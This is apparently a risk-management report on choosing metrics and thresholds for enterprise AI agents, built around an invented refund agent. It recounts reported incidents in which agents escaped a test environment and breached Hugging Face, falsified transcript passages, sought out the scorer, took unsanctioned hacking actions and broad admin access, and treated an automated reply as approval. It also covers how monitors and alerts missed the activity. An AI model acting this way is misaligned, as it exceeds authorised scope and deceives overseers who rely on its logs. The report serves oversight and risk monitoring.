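# Key risk indicators for autonomous AI agents in enterprises: choosing metrics and setting thresholds

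## What a key risk indicator is, and what changes when the worker is an AI agent

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a metric that tracks an organisation's exposure to an important risk, so that managers learn of growing exposure while they can still act. Banks and other large firms have long used KRIs to watch for fraud, processing errors and failing computer systems. Staff turnover is a typical KRI because mistakes may increase when experienced clerks leave faster than usual.

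Companies now give some of that clerical work to AI agents, which answer customers, write code, and move documents and money through internal systems. An agent does not behave quite like a clerk or ordinary software, so some of the indicators that suit those two do not suit agents.

### One refund, step by step

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and says that agents typically plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. In this report, an AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step.

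An invented retailer uses an AI agent that handles 50,000 refund cases a month and may refund up to $500 without approval. A customer writes that a $120 coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank. The agent looks up the order, then opens the customer's record to check that the account matches the sender and shows no earlier refund for the same machine. It retrieves the returns policy and asks the courier's system for the delivery date. The machine was delivered nine days ago and the policy allows thirty days, so the agent instructs the payment system to return $120 to the customer's card. It then emails the customer to confirm the refund.

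Each of those six requests to another system is a tool call. Six is also the retailer's average, which makes 300,000 tool calls a month. The language model picks the next call after each reply instead of following a preset sequence, so on another day it might change the order or leave a check out. The first four calls only read data, while the last two have effects outside the agent, including an email that cannot be recalled.

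A trace is the stored record of the whole case, including the customer's message, the six calls, the replies to them and the final email. Scope is the set of actions, data and systems that the retailer has authorised the agent to use for its task. Here it covers the record and orders of the customer whose case is open, the returns policy, the courier's system, messages to that customer and refunds up to $500. A person must approve larger refunds, which is one of several levels of human involvement that IMDA lists. Scope can be much narrower than what the agent can technically do. For example, the agent's login to the customer database may open every customer's record, but only one of those records is in scope in any given case.

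The retailer tracks two harms, wrongful refunds, which are frequent and small, and unnecessary access to other customers' records, which is rare and serious. Suppose the buyer of the coffee machine had mistyped her order number. The agent searches by surname and finds four accounts. The postcodes in the list are enough to identify hers, but the agent opens all four. She receives the right refund and a courteous email, but the agent has accessed three strangers' addresses and purchases without needing to.

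Either harm is a loss event when it happens. A near miss is an event that could have become a loss event but didn't, because a safeguard stopped it or because it happened to do no harm. For example, the payment system blocks an unapproved refund of $620, or the agent pays a claim without checking the policy and the claim turns out to be valid.

### Indicators of risk, control and performance

The usual vocabulary comes from operational risk management, which deals with failures of people, processes and systems. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), guidance from a professional body for risk managers, defines an indicator as any metric that can monitor a known exposure over time. An indicator is "key" when it tracks an especially important risk or tracks a risk especially well, and ideally it does both. A key risk indicator (KRI) needs an explicit relationship to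 the risk it represents. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works; one of the Institute's examples is the number of user access rights not reviewed on time. A key performance indicator (KPI) measures progress against a target, such as hours of system outage or the share of automated processes that need manual intervention.

Relabeling existing KPIs as KRIs may not work. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) explains why with an example about unpaid invoices. (The paper was commissioned by COSO, a joint body of five accounting, finance and auditing associations.) A company sells on credit and wants to limit its losses from customers who never pay. Its write-offs in the latest month, quarter or year are a KPI, because they measure failures to pay that have already happened. The reported financial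 results of its 25 largest customers could serve as a KRI, since a customer whose own business is weakening may stop paying some months from now. Both metrics serve the same objective, but the customers' results come earlier in the chain of causes.

For the refund agent, the total value of wrongful refunds that auditors found last month is like the write-offs. The share of refunds that the agent paid without first reading the order is more like the customers' financial results, because it measures a condition that could lead to losses, even if no money has been lost yet.

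Beasley and colleagues use "KRI" only for early signals, whereas the Institute also includes metrics of present exposure and past events. The wider definition seems better for agents. A company new to them has little history to show which early signals are reliable, while a count of wrongful refunds is at least about the harm itself.

Nor does a metric belong to one type for good. In a trading firm, dealers strike the deals, a confirmation team checks the details of each with the other party, and a settlement team then settles what each side owes. The Institute of Operational Risk considers what the number of unconfirmed trades means to each of them:

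- For the confirmation team it is a KCI, since it counts the trades that their check has not yet cleared.
- For the dealers it is at best a KPI, a measure of their own errors that somebody else caught.
- For the settlement team it is a KRI, because an unconfirmed trade is more likely to fail at settlement or end in default.

The retailer has a similar metric, which tracks refunds above $500 that the agent tried to pay without approval and the payment system refused. The engineers who maintain the cap can use it as a KCI. For the team that writes the agent's instructions, it is a KPI, a rate of mistakes to reduce. The manager responsible for refund losses should treat it as a KRI, because an agent that often misjudges large refunds probably misjudges small ones too, and the cap doesn't block refunds below $500.

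What readers need from an indicator also depends on their seniority. In the summary of its revised guidance, the Institute of Operational Risk says that line managers look for changes in exposure in a particular process, senior managers look for strained resources and weak controls, and the board needs to know whether the firm is operating within its risk appetite. There is little point in arguing over a metric's type until it has a named reader and a decision that depends on it.

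### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before a loss event, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Most managers would prefer leading indicators. Beasley and colleagues describe a chain of family buffet restaurants that tracks petrol prices. When petrol costs more, families have less to spend and eat out less often, so the chain can promote cheaper options before its revenue falls.

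The Institute considers truly leading indicators rare and gives several reasons in its guidance. Data take time to collect, check and distribute, so almost any figure describes the past by the time a manager sees it. Projecting a past trend forward works only if everything else stays the same. A leading indicator has to measure a cause of the loss in the firm's people, processes, technology or market, and a single metric of that kind seldom predicts much without others to give it context. Many metrics also combine information about the past, present and future. Unresolved complaints, for example, concern past failures and need attention now, and some may turn into lawsuits later.

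The retailer's audited wrongful refunds are a lagging indicator. Two possible leading indicators are the number of edits to the agent's instructions since its last test and the number of changes to the returns policy that those instructions do not yet reflect. Both are plausible causes of wrongful refunds, but evidence is needed to show whether either one precedes them. The retailer would also have less time to act on a warning than the restaurant chain, which can print new menus, because a bad edit to an agent's instructions can produce a wrongful refund in the very next case.

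An indicator's value means little without a baseline, the range of its values in normal operation. For example, 40 refused payments in a week is a lot only if an ordinary week has far fewer. If an indicator counts cases flagged by an automatic check, its value also depends on the quality of the check. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the check flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Suppose that 500 of the month's 50,000 cases contain a wrongful refund, and that a check flags 800 cases, 400 of them correctly. Its detection rate is 400/500, or 80%, and its precision is 400/800, or 50%. The count of flagged cases is 300 higher than the true number of wrongful refunds, even though the check missed 100 of them.

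### From appetite to trigger

An indicator leads to action only if somebody has decided beforehand how much is too much. That decision starts with the board's risk appetite and ends with a trigger, which is a rule about who does what. Risk managers use the terms in between loosely, and the Institute treats "threshold" and "limit" as near synonyms. Distinguishing them is useful with an agent, because crossing an alert threshold calls in a person, while crossing a limit restricts what the agent can do.

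| Step | What it fixes | For wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The kinds and amount of risk the board will accept | Small refund errors are an acceptable price for quick service |
| ↓ Tolerance | The acceptable loss or number of events in a period, as a quantity | A sum in dollars per month |
| ↓ Limit | The indicator value that corresponds to the tolerance; beyond it the organisation restricts or stops the agent | A share of audited refunds that prove wrongful |
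| ↓ Alert threshold | A value short of the limit, at which a named person must act | A lower share, which the head of refunds must look into |
| ↓ Trigger | The rule for what happens, and who does it, at each value | At the threshold, the head of refunds reviews recent cases; at the limit, every refund needs human approval |

### Why indicators for staff and software fall short

A monthly report is often enough for staff turnover, but it is too infrequent for the refund agent, which makes about seven tool calls a minute, day and night. A fault that appears on the first of the month affects about 1,700 cases a day until somebody reads the figures. IMDA warns that agents make decisions so quickly that it is hard to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Continuous human monitoring is a poor remedy because people tire of alerts and come to trust the agent too readily.

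Errors also cluster differently. A clerk who misreads the returns policy gets only her own cases wrong. The agent handles every case with the same model and instructions, so one misreading can affect all the cases of a type. If 2% of requests concern partly delivered orders and the agent misjudges every one of them, the retailer has 1,000 wrong decisions a month from an agent that may be right 98% of the time. The Institute's advice to collect data at the lowest level of detail, such as by type of transaction, matters more for agents than for clerks because the overall average hides this kind of fault. Mistakes can also grow within a case. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up a stock figure early in a supply-chain task, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little.

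A workforce turns over slowly, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight because a supplier has updated the model or somebody has rewritten a line of the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards institute NIST, records that practitioners find it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. IMDA recommends a review after model updates and changes to tools, and a lighter one after small refinements of a prompt, though it also cautions that small modifications can have large effects in a complex system. After any such change, the old baseline may no longer describe how the agent behaves. Even without a change, the same input can lead to different behaviour, according to the NIST report, so a bad case that comes out well on a second run is weak evidence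 that the fault has gone.

Ordinary software performs the operations that its programmers wrote, and a tester can list them. An agent chooses its own sequence of actions, and some of what it does will not have been anticipated. Google and several Singapore government bodies saw a mild case of this in a trial of agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent had to fill in applications for social assistance, and the testers gave it some personal details that the application did not need, to see whether it would leave them out. IMDA reports that the agent often included them, but gives no figure. The agent's logged reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the extra details relevant and sometimes presumed that it had to include everything it had received. This is a good reason to define scope by what the agent may do, because any departure from that scope can then count towards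 an indicator, whereas a list of forbidden actions covers only what somebody foresaw.

### Normal uptime, exceeded scope

IT departments routinely monitor uptime, the share of time a system is available, and latency, the time it takes to respond. Rao and colleagues place speed and downtime under operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains a consistent service. They treat functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended, as a separate category. They add that the monitoring tools developed for ordinary software and earlier machine learning cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require.

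In the case of the customer with the mistyped order number, the agent requested four records and the database returned them all promptly and without an error, because the agent's login permits it to open any of them. Uptime was perfect and latency was normal, but these metrics measure how the systems responded to the calls, not whether the agent should have made them. They can even improve as behaviour gets worse. For example, an agent that stops checking the returns policy makes one fewer call per case and closes its cases sooner. Error rates also mislead. If the retailer had restricted the login to the customer whose case was open, the database would have refused the three needless requests, so the safer set-up would have logged more errors.

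Uptime and latency still matter, since customers wait for their money during an outage. But measuring a tool call alone can't show whether it was in scope, because that depends on the case the call serves. To find the three times the agent opened a record needlessly, someone has to compare the customer number in each record request with the customer number of the case, so the trace must include both.

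## What evidence links a metric to harmful agent behaviour

Comparing customer numbers gives the retailer a metric that needs little further support, because each mismatch is close to being the harm itself. Most candidate indicators are further removed from a loss. For example, the retailer might count the tool calls that other systems refuse, the refunds that the agent pays without reading the returns policy, or the cases in which it keeps trying after the usual steps have failed. Refused calls cause no loss themselves, so they are worth tracking as a KRI only if there is evidence that losses are more likely when refusals are high.

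### Four grades of evidence

| Grade | What it consists of | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | A causal story that leads from the metric to the harm | Why the two might rise together | That they do, or how strongly |
| Incident reconstruction | The dated record of one harm, read backwards | That a sign came before the harm, and how long people had to act | How often the same sign appears and no harm follows |
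| Controlled test | Repeated runs that differ in one known respect | That a different model, instruction or tool changes behaviour under the test's conditions | How often the behaviour occurs in a company's own work |
| Measured association in deployment | Counts of harm when the metric is high and when it is low | Whether harm is more frequent when the metric is high, and by how much | That lowering the metric would prevent harm |

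A plausible mechanism linking a metric to harm is limited evidence, because such mechanisms are easy to find. For example, refused calls could be a warning sign, since an agent that keeps asking for records it may not open has probably misunderstood its scope, and the same misunderstanding will do damage wherever no system refuses the request. But a restricted login also produces more refusals, so a high count may simply reflect good defences. A plausible mechanism is enough to justify trialling a metric, but a limit that stops an agent should rest on further evidence.

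The grades aren't a strict ranking, because a careful test can be stronger evidence than an association based on a handful of incidents. For a harm that happens once in several years, a single company may never have enough incidents to measure an association.

### Six incidents in 40 agent-weeks

Suppose the retailer runs eight agents, including the refund agent, and reviews 50 weeks of records, which gives 400 agent-weeks. For each agent-week, the retailer notes whether other systems refused many or few of the agent's calls and whether the agent caused an incident. Agents caused incidents in 6 of the 40 agent-weeks with many refusals and in 9 of the 360 with few. The risks are 15% and 2.5%, so the risk ratio is 6.

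With so few incidents, the ratio is uncertain. The usual method for a 95% interval works with the logarithm of the ratio and assumes at most one incident per agent-week. The standard error is

√(1/6 − 1/40 + 1/9 − 1/360) = 0.5

The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, so the 95% confidence interval on the log scale is 1.79 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or 0.81 to 2.77. This corresponds to ratios of about 2 to 16. The association is probably real, but there is too little data to distinguish a doubling of the risk from a sixteenfold increase. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/6 and 1/9, which are the reciprocals of the incident counts. Another twenty incidents would therefore narrow the interval far more than another thousand weeks without incidents.

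The result also depends on the timing of a few incidents. If three of the six had fallen in weeks with few refusals, the ratio would be 2.25 and the interval about 0.7 to 7.6, which includes 1, the value for no association. The method also assumes that the incidents are independent. If one bad edit to a shared instruction caused four of the six, the retailer has only three independent events, and the true interval is wider than the calculated one.

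Confounding is a different problem, and more data of the same kind won't cure it. A confounder is something that raises both the metric and the harm. Sales are a likely one, since they bring unusual orders, which lead to more refused calls and more mistakes. Splitting the same 400 agent-weeks by season might give this:

| | Many refused calls | Few refused calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sale weeks | 6 incidents in 30 | 6 incidents in 30 |
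| Ordinary weeks | 0 incidents in 10 | 3 incidents in 330 |
| All weeks | 6 incidents in 40 | 9 incidents in 360 |

During sales, the risk is 20% whether refusals are high or low, and there is no sign that it varies with refusals in ordinary weeks either. The ratio of 6 arises because most weeks with many refusals are sale weeks. Refused calls are therefore a proxy for the sales calendar, which the retailer knows months ahead. Rewriting the agent's instructions to reduce refusals would not prevent any incidents.

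The way incidents are found can also distort the ratio. If a burst of refusals prompts an engineer to read that week's traces, she will find problems that would have gone unnoticed in a quiet week, and the ratio will rise even if the agent behaved the same in both. Auditing the same random share of cases every week avoids this. The retailer should also check the order of events, since refusals on a Thursday can't predict an incident on the Tuesday before. It should choose the metric, and the cut-off between "many" and "few", before looking at the results, because about one in 20 metrics unrelated to incidents will produce a 95% interval that excludes 1 by chance.

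Even if the ratio of 6 were sound, 9 of the 15 incidents would still fall in weeks with few refusals, and 34 of the 40 weeks with many refusals had no incident.

### What preceded the Hugging Face breach

Most public evidence about AI agents comes from incidents and tests, and very little of it measures the association between a metric and harmful behaviour in ordinary use. In the best documented incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill in July, in an environment that the company had meant to isolate from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

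OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, conducted a separate investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

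The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. In its technical report, OpenAI dates several signs that a metric could have picked up:

| Date | Sign | Response | Distance from July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team noticed an agent using a message board, and internet access that the rules disallowed | The board was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 alert | 46 days before |
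| June 27 | An alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that stopping the run was not required | 14 days before |
| July 5 | An alert after heavy agent traffic had brought down a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline and removed credentials; the tests resumed on July 7 | 6 days before |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual requests concerning identities and permissions | OpenAI began to stop the runs and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day | 8 days after |

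People had seen three of the four signs before any outsider was harmed, so a lack of data does not explain the breach. The responders had identified the message board on June 27, but they had no rule requiring them to stop the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI was slow to detect the breach, and did so partly by accident. The July 19 alert concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face until a day later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose agent it was. Hugging Face therefore took at most five days to notice the attack, compared with eight or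 nine for OpenAI.

A reconstruction starts from a breach, so it leaves out the times the same signs led to nothing. The dates in the table therefore can't show how often a network-scanning alert precedes a breach. Staff should stop the agent every time if the rate is one alert in two, but they will soon learn to ignore the alert if it is one in two thousand.

OpenAI's figures on task difficulty are slightly stronger evidence because they include a comparison group. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. The mechanism is plausible, since an agent that finds no permitted route and doesn't give up will try others. For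 the refund agent, the nearest equivalent is a case with no good answer, such as a refund request for an order that isn't in the database. Long, unsuccessful cases of this kind are a reasonable candidate for an indicator. But the factor of 47 comes from one incident, in which agents read one another's messages, and OpenAI looked for the pattern after it knew the outcome.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But it also says that it used lessons from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. Hindsight therefore affects this finding also, and the monitors may still miss the next incident.

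METR's independent investigation also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from July 7 or later, so the evidence for the earlier signs comes only from OpenAI. There was so much material that the team had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified, although OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. A company that counts refused payments is better off taking the number from the payment system, because the agent cannot edit that system's log.

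The two accounts also emphasise different motives. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and it acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

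### Incidents with thinner records

The public record on other 2026 incidents is much shorter. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions in a single sentence that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March for two hours before anyone caught it. It describes no earlier sign. The detection time is still informative. Two hours is short compared with a monthly reporting cycle, but it is long enough for the retailer's refund agent to handle about 140 cases and make more than 800 tool calls.

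In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and had accessed both public and non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives no date for the break-in or its discovery, so its account cannot be used to identify a warning sign or calculate a detection time. The same article also reports that models made by Anthropic, another AI company, entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet. For choosing an indicator, one incident with a full timeline is more useful than a long list of incidents without one.

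### What the British tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

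Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. The runs were not independent, because most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, both in one of its 35 runs. This apparently large difference between the models may come from very few separate events.

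The conditions were also far from those of an ordinary company. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the exercise seem impossible to solve without leaving the agent's scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. As at OpenAI, agents facing a task that seemed impossible looked for a way around it, although AISI notes that some did so even when they had the instructions they needed.

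The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut down every run within an hour. Detection therefore took up to three days, and containment took at most an hour. AISI concludes that dedicated real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

In September, AISI published a comparison of models in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, attacked software outside the test's scope and completed the attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, while GPT-5.5 completed none. AISI had again switched off the hacking filters. When stricter instructions limited the agent to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated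 reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would elsewhere.

Dividing 29.2 by 6.3 gives a ratio of about 4.6. Help Net Security reports the percentages without the number of runs, so the uncertainty in this ratio can't be calculated. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks and 3, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 15. A result of "none" is also uncertain, since no attacks in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

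A test by OpenAI ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It gave them difficult or impossible tasks, without the commercial product's safeguards, and recorded whether they went beyond the targets they had permission to attack. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Both results may well be correct. OpenAI had based its test on lessons from the Hugging Face incident and was also training its newer models to stop safely at impossible tasks, so Astra may have been better prepared for this test than for AISI's simulation. A company that had read only one of the two results would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model stays in scope.

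OpenAI's safety overview for Astra provides evidence closer to office work. It found that in realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take excessive access. These are roughly the harms the retailer worries about. However, the finding comes from the vendor, and it may not apply to the retailer's agent, which has its own instructions, tools and customers.

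In an experiment that OpenAI ran after the July breach, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold on the same hacking tasks when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial product. Because the set-up matters this much, the retailer can't borrow a rate from any of these tests. If it applied AISI's 8.2% to its own 50,000 cases, it would expect about 4,100 cases of unsanctioned activity every month, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave 41. Neither figure is a usable estimate for an agent that looks up orders and pays refunds. The retailer can still use the tests to identify conditions that make trouble more likely, such as impossible tasks, loose instructions and access that the task doesn't need.

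Tests of how well a model attacks on instruction are even further from a KRI. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that the network had no security team, real users or cloud services, and that a misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Because the agents were following instructions, the result is evidence of how much damage an agent could do if it left its scope, and how quickly, but not of how often an agent would do so unprompted. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so an attack of that length could start and finish between two weekly risk reports.

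The retailer could run a more relevant test itself, on a copy of its systems with invented customers. It would write a case with a mistyped order number and run it 400 times with the current instructions and 400 times with a proposed new version. If the agent opened strangers' records in 12 runs with the old instructions and 36 with the new, the ratio would be 3, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 5.7. Because nothing else differed, the new instructions would be the cause. The retailer could also use the 800 runs to test a candidate indicator, by checking whether refused calls were more common in the 48 bad runs than in the rest. The runs don't measure how many real customers mistype their order numbers.

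### Near misses and serious harm

When serious harm is too rare to count, near misses are a natural substitute. Safety managers often picture accidents as a pyramid, with many near misses and minor injuries at the base for each disaster at the top, and assume that reducing these smaller incidents will also reduce disasters.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170, is the standard warning against assuming that an improving safety metric means other risks are under control. An independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker examined safety at BP's American refineries and reported in 2007 that BP had relied heavily on personal injury rates, which mostly reflect events such as falls and vehicle accidents. The rates were improving, and BP mistakenly took this to mean that it was also controlling the risk of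 fires, leaks and explosions. That risk depends on the condition of equipment, the handling of alarms and the way staff start up a unit, all of which can get worse while a refinery gets better at preventing falls.

The retailer could make the same mistake with its two harms if it tracked only wrongful refunds, which are easy to count. An agent that opens four customers' records to be sure of finding the right one may make fewer refund errors than an agent that opens only one, so wrongful refunds could fall while intrusions into customers' records rise.

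There is a hint of the same thing in AISI's tests of models. In a separate set of hacking exercises, AISI counted how often models cheated by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. The Decoder reports rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models. The highest, for GPT-5.4, is based on 67 of 475 runs, a far more solid count than those in the July incident. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Yet in the September simulation, GPT-5.5 completed no attacks outside the scope, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs. Two models and a small number of attacks prove little, but anyone using the cheating rate as an indicator of the more serious behaviour would have seen hardly any difference between the two models.

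Near misses are more informative when they share a cause with the harm. At OpenAI, the unauthorised messages and internet access in May involved the same software service as the activity that ended at Hugging Face, and both came from attempts to finish a blocked task. If the refund agent's search returns several customers and the agent requests more than one of their records, that is a near miss for unnecessary access, even if a permission check blocks the extra requests. A refused refund of $620 isn't a near miss for unnecessary access, because the agent can misjudge an amount without opening a record it doesn't need. Before adopting a near miss as an indicator, the retailer should be able to name the safeguard or luck that kept it from becoming the loss event.

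The retailer can check whether such near misses predict wrongful refunds, but not whether they predict serious access to customers' records. With 500 wrongful refunds a month, a few weeks of audits would show whether skipped policy checks are associated with more errors. If serious access to customers' records happens once a year, the retailer would need 15 years to collect 15 incidents, as many as in the 400 agent-weeks, and the agent would have changed many times by then.

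### The record in banking

Banks have used KRIs for years and record their operational losses, so they should be able to check whether the indicators rose before the losses. Published tests of this seem to be scarce, and practitioners' opinions are much easier to find. In a 2016 panel discussion, *Integrating KRI frameworks into risk assessments*, Ann Rodriguez of GE Capital said that financial firms had promoted KRIs for over a decade as the future of predictive risk management and that "so far they haven't lived up to expectations". She blamed this largely on the immaturity of risk management in general. Her criticism carries slightly more weight than praise would have, because a vendor of risk-management software sponsored the discussion, but it is still one manager's impression. It also fits the Institute of Operational Risk's view that truly leading indicators are rare.

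Kenneth Wainwright, an audit manager at Citi, proposed a test in the same discussion. He would ask a firm with 60, 100 or 300 KRIs to show how it could have used them to identify its previous losses or to help staff escalate past incidents sooner. This back-test is a good way to expose indicators that have never moved before something went wrong. On its own it is too lenient, because it looks only at periods that ended in a loss, so an indicator that is always high would pass.

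For wrongful refunds, the retailer can make the test stricter with little extra effort. It could choose its indicators and cut-offs using the first six months of audited cases, then apply them unchanged to the next six months, including weeks with no wrongful refunds.

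## Indicators that apply to every agent

The retailer's agents do different jobs, but all of them log in to other systems and make tool calls, and any of them can act outside its scope. The retailer can therefore measure some things the same way for every agent. The table lists eight such indicators. Exposure indicators measure how much harm an agent could do, behaviour indicators measure what it does, and control indicators measure how well people catch and stop it.

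| Group | Indicator and formula | Data source | Harm it concerns | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Monitored share: agents that are on the register and send traces ÷ agents discovered | Agent register; searches of login keys and network traffic | Any harm by an agent that nobody watches | Leads |
| Exposure | Unused permissions: permissions unused for 90 days ÷ permissions granted | Access-control system; tool-call logs | Access to records or functions that the task doesn't need | Leads |
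| Exposure | Unapproved consequential calls: calls without approval that are irreversible or reach outsiders ÷ all tool calls | Tool-call logs; a label for each tool | Wrong payments and messages | Leads |
| Exposure | Untested changes: number of changes to model, prompt or tools since the last evaluation | Version history; supplier notices | New errors that a change introduces | Leads |
| Behaviour | Out-of-scope attempts: attempts ÷ tool calls × 1,000 | Refusal logs; comparison of traces with scope | Unnecessary access, unauthorised payments | Leads if the call fails; coincides with the harm if it succeeds |
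| Behaviour | Harmful-error rate: audited cases with a harmful error ÷ cases audited | Random sample of completed cases | Wrongful refunds | Lags |
| Control | Approval rate with review time: requests approved ÷ requests decided; median seconds per decision | Log of the approval system | Harmful actions that reviewers let through | Leads |
| Control | Time to detect: detection − first harmful action. Time to stop: agent's last call − detection | Traces; alert log; incident records | The size of any loss | Lags |

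### Agents nobody has registered

The other seven indicators cover only agents that somebody knows about. Suppose the retailer believes it runs eight agents and searches for them in two ways. A search of API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach other systems, finds eight agents. A search of network traffic for calls to language models finds six, including four that the key search also found. Of the ten agents found in total, two are unregistered, and one of the eight registered agents has stopped sending traces, so the monitored share is 7/10, or 70%.

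This indicator is misleading when the search is poor. A company that stops looking for agents will soon report 100%, and searching harder will lower the monitored share. A company can roughly correct for missed agents by using the overlap between two searches, the same method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The key search found four of the six agents in the traffic search, or two-thirds. If the searches are independent, the eight agents found by the key search are also about two-thirds of the total. The total would then be about twelve, and the monitored share would be 7/12, or 58%. Even twelve may be too low, because neither search would find an agent that an employee runs from a private account on a supplier's website.

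There seem to be few public measurements of this share and little evidence that companies with a lower share lose more. The case for the indicator rests on reasoning about why a lower share would lead to losses, and on incidents such as the one at OpenAI, where one team knew about the agents' message board long before the people who handled a later alert did.

### Permissions the agent doesn't need

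Suppose the refund agent's login has 20 permissions and the agent has used six of them in the past 90 days. The unused share is 14/20, or 70%. The unused permissions might include canceling orders or changing delivery addresses, and the agent could do harm with them if it made a mistake or followed a hostile instruction hidden in a customer's message.

The best evidence on excess permissions comes from coding agents. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where someone asked the company's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control instead, and an automatic check blocked the action. Users also grant broad permissions themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval.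 Many of these rules cover every command that starts Python, which amounts to permission for almost anything. These figures show that excess permissions are common, but they don't measure how often those permissions lead to harm.

Counting unused permissions can understate unnecessary access, because the count leaves out broad permissions in daily use, such as the refund agent's access to every customer's record. If the retailer has two million customers and the agent handles 50,000 cases a month, it needs at most 2.5% of the records it can open that month. That percentage is a better measure of unnecessary access than the 14 idle permissions. The count can also overstate unnecessary access, since an agent may need a permission only in January, when customers return Christmas presents.

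### Where the figures on "action" tools come from

If each of the month's cases ends in a refund and an email, the agent makes 100,000 consequential calls. Suppose 2,000 of the refunds exceed $500 and a person approves them. The remaining 98,000 consequential calls are 33% of the 300,000 calls.

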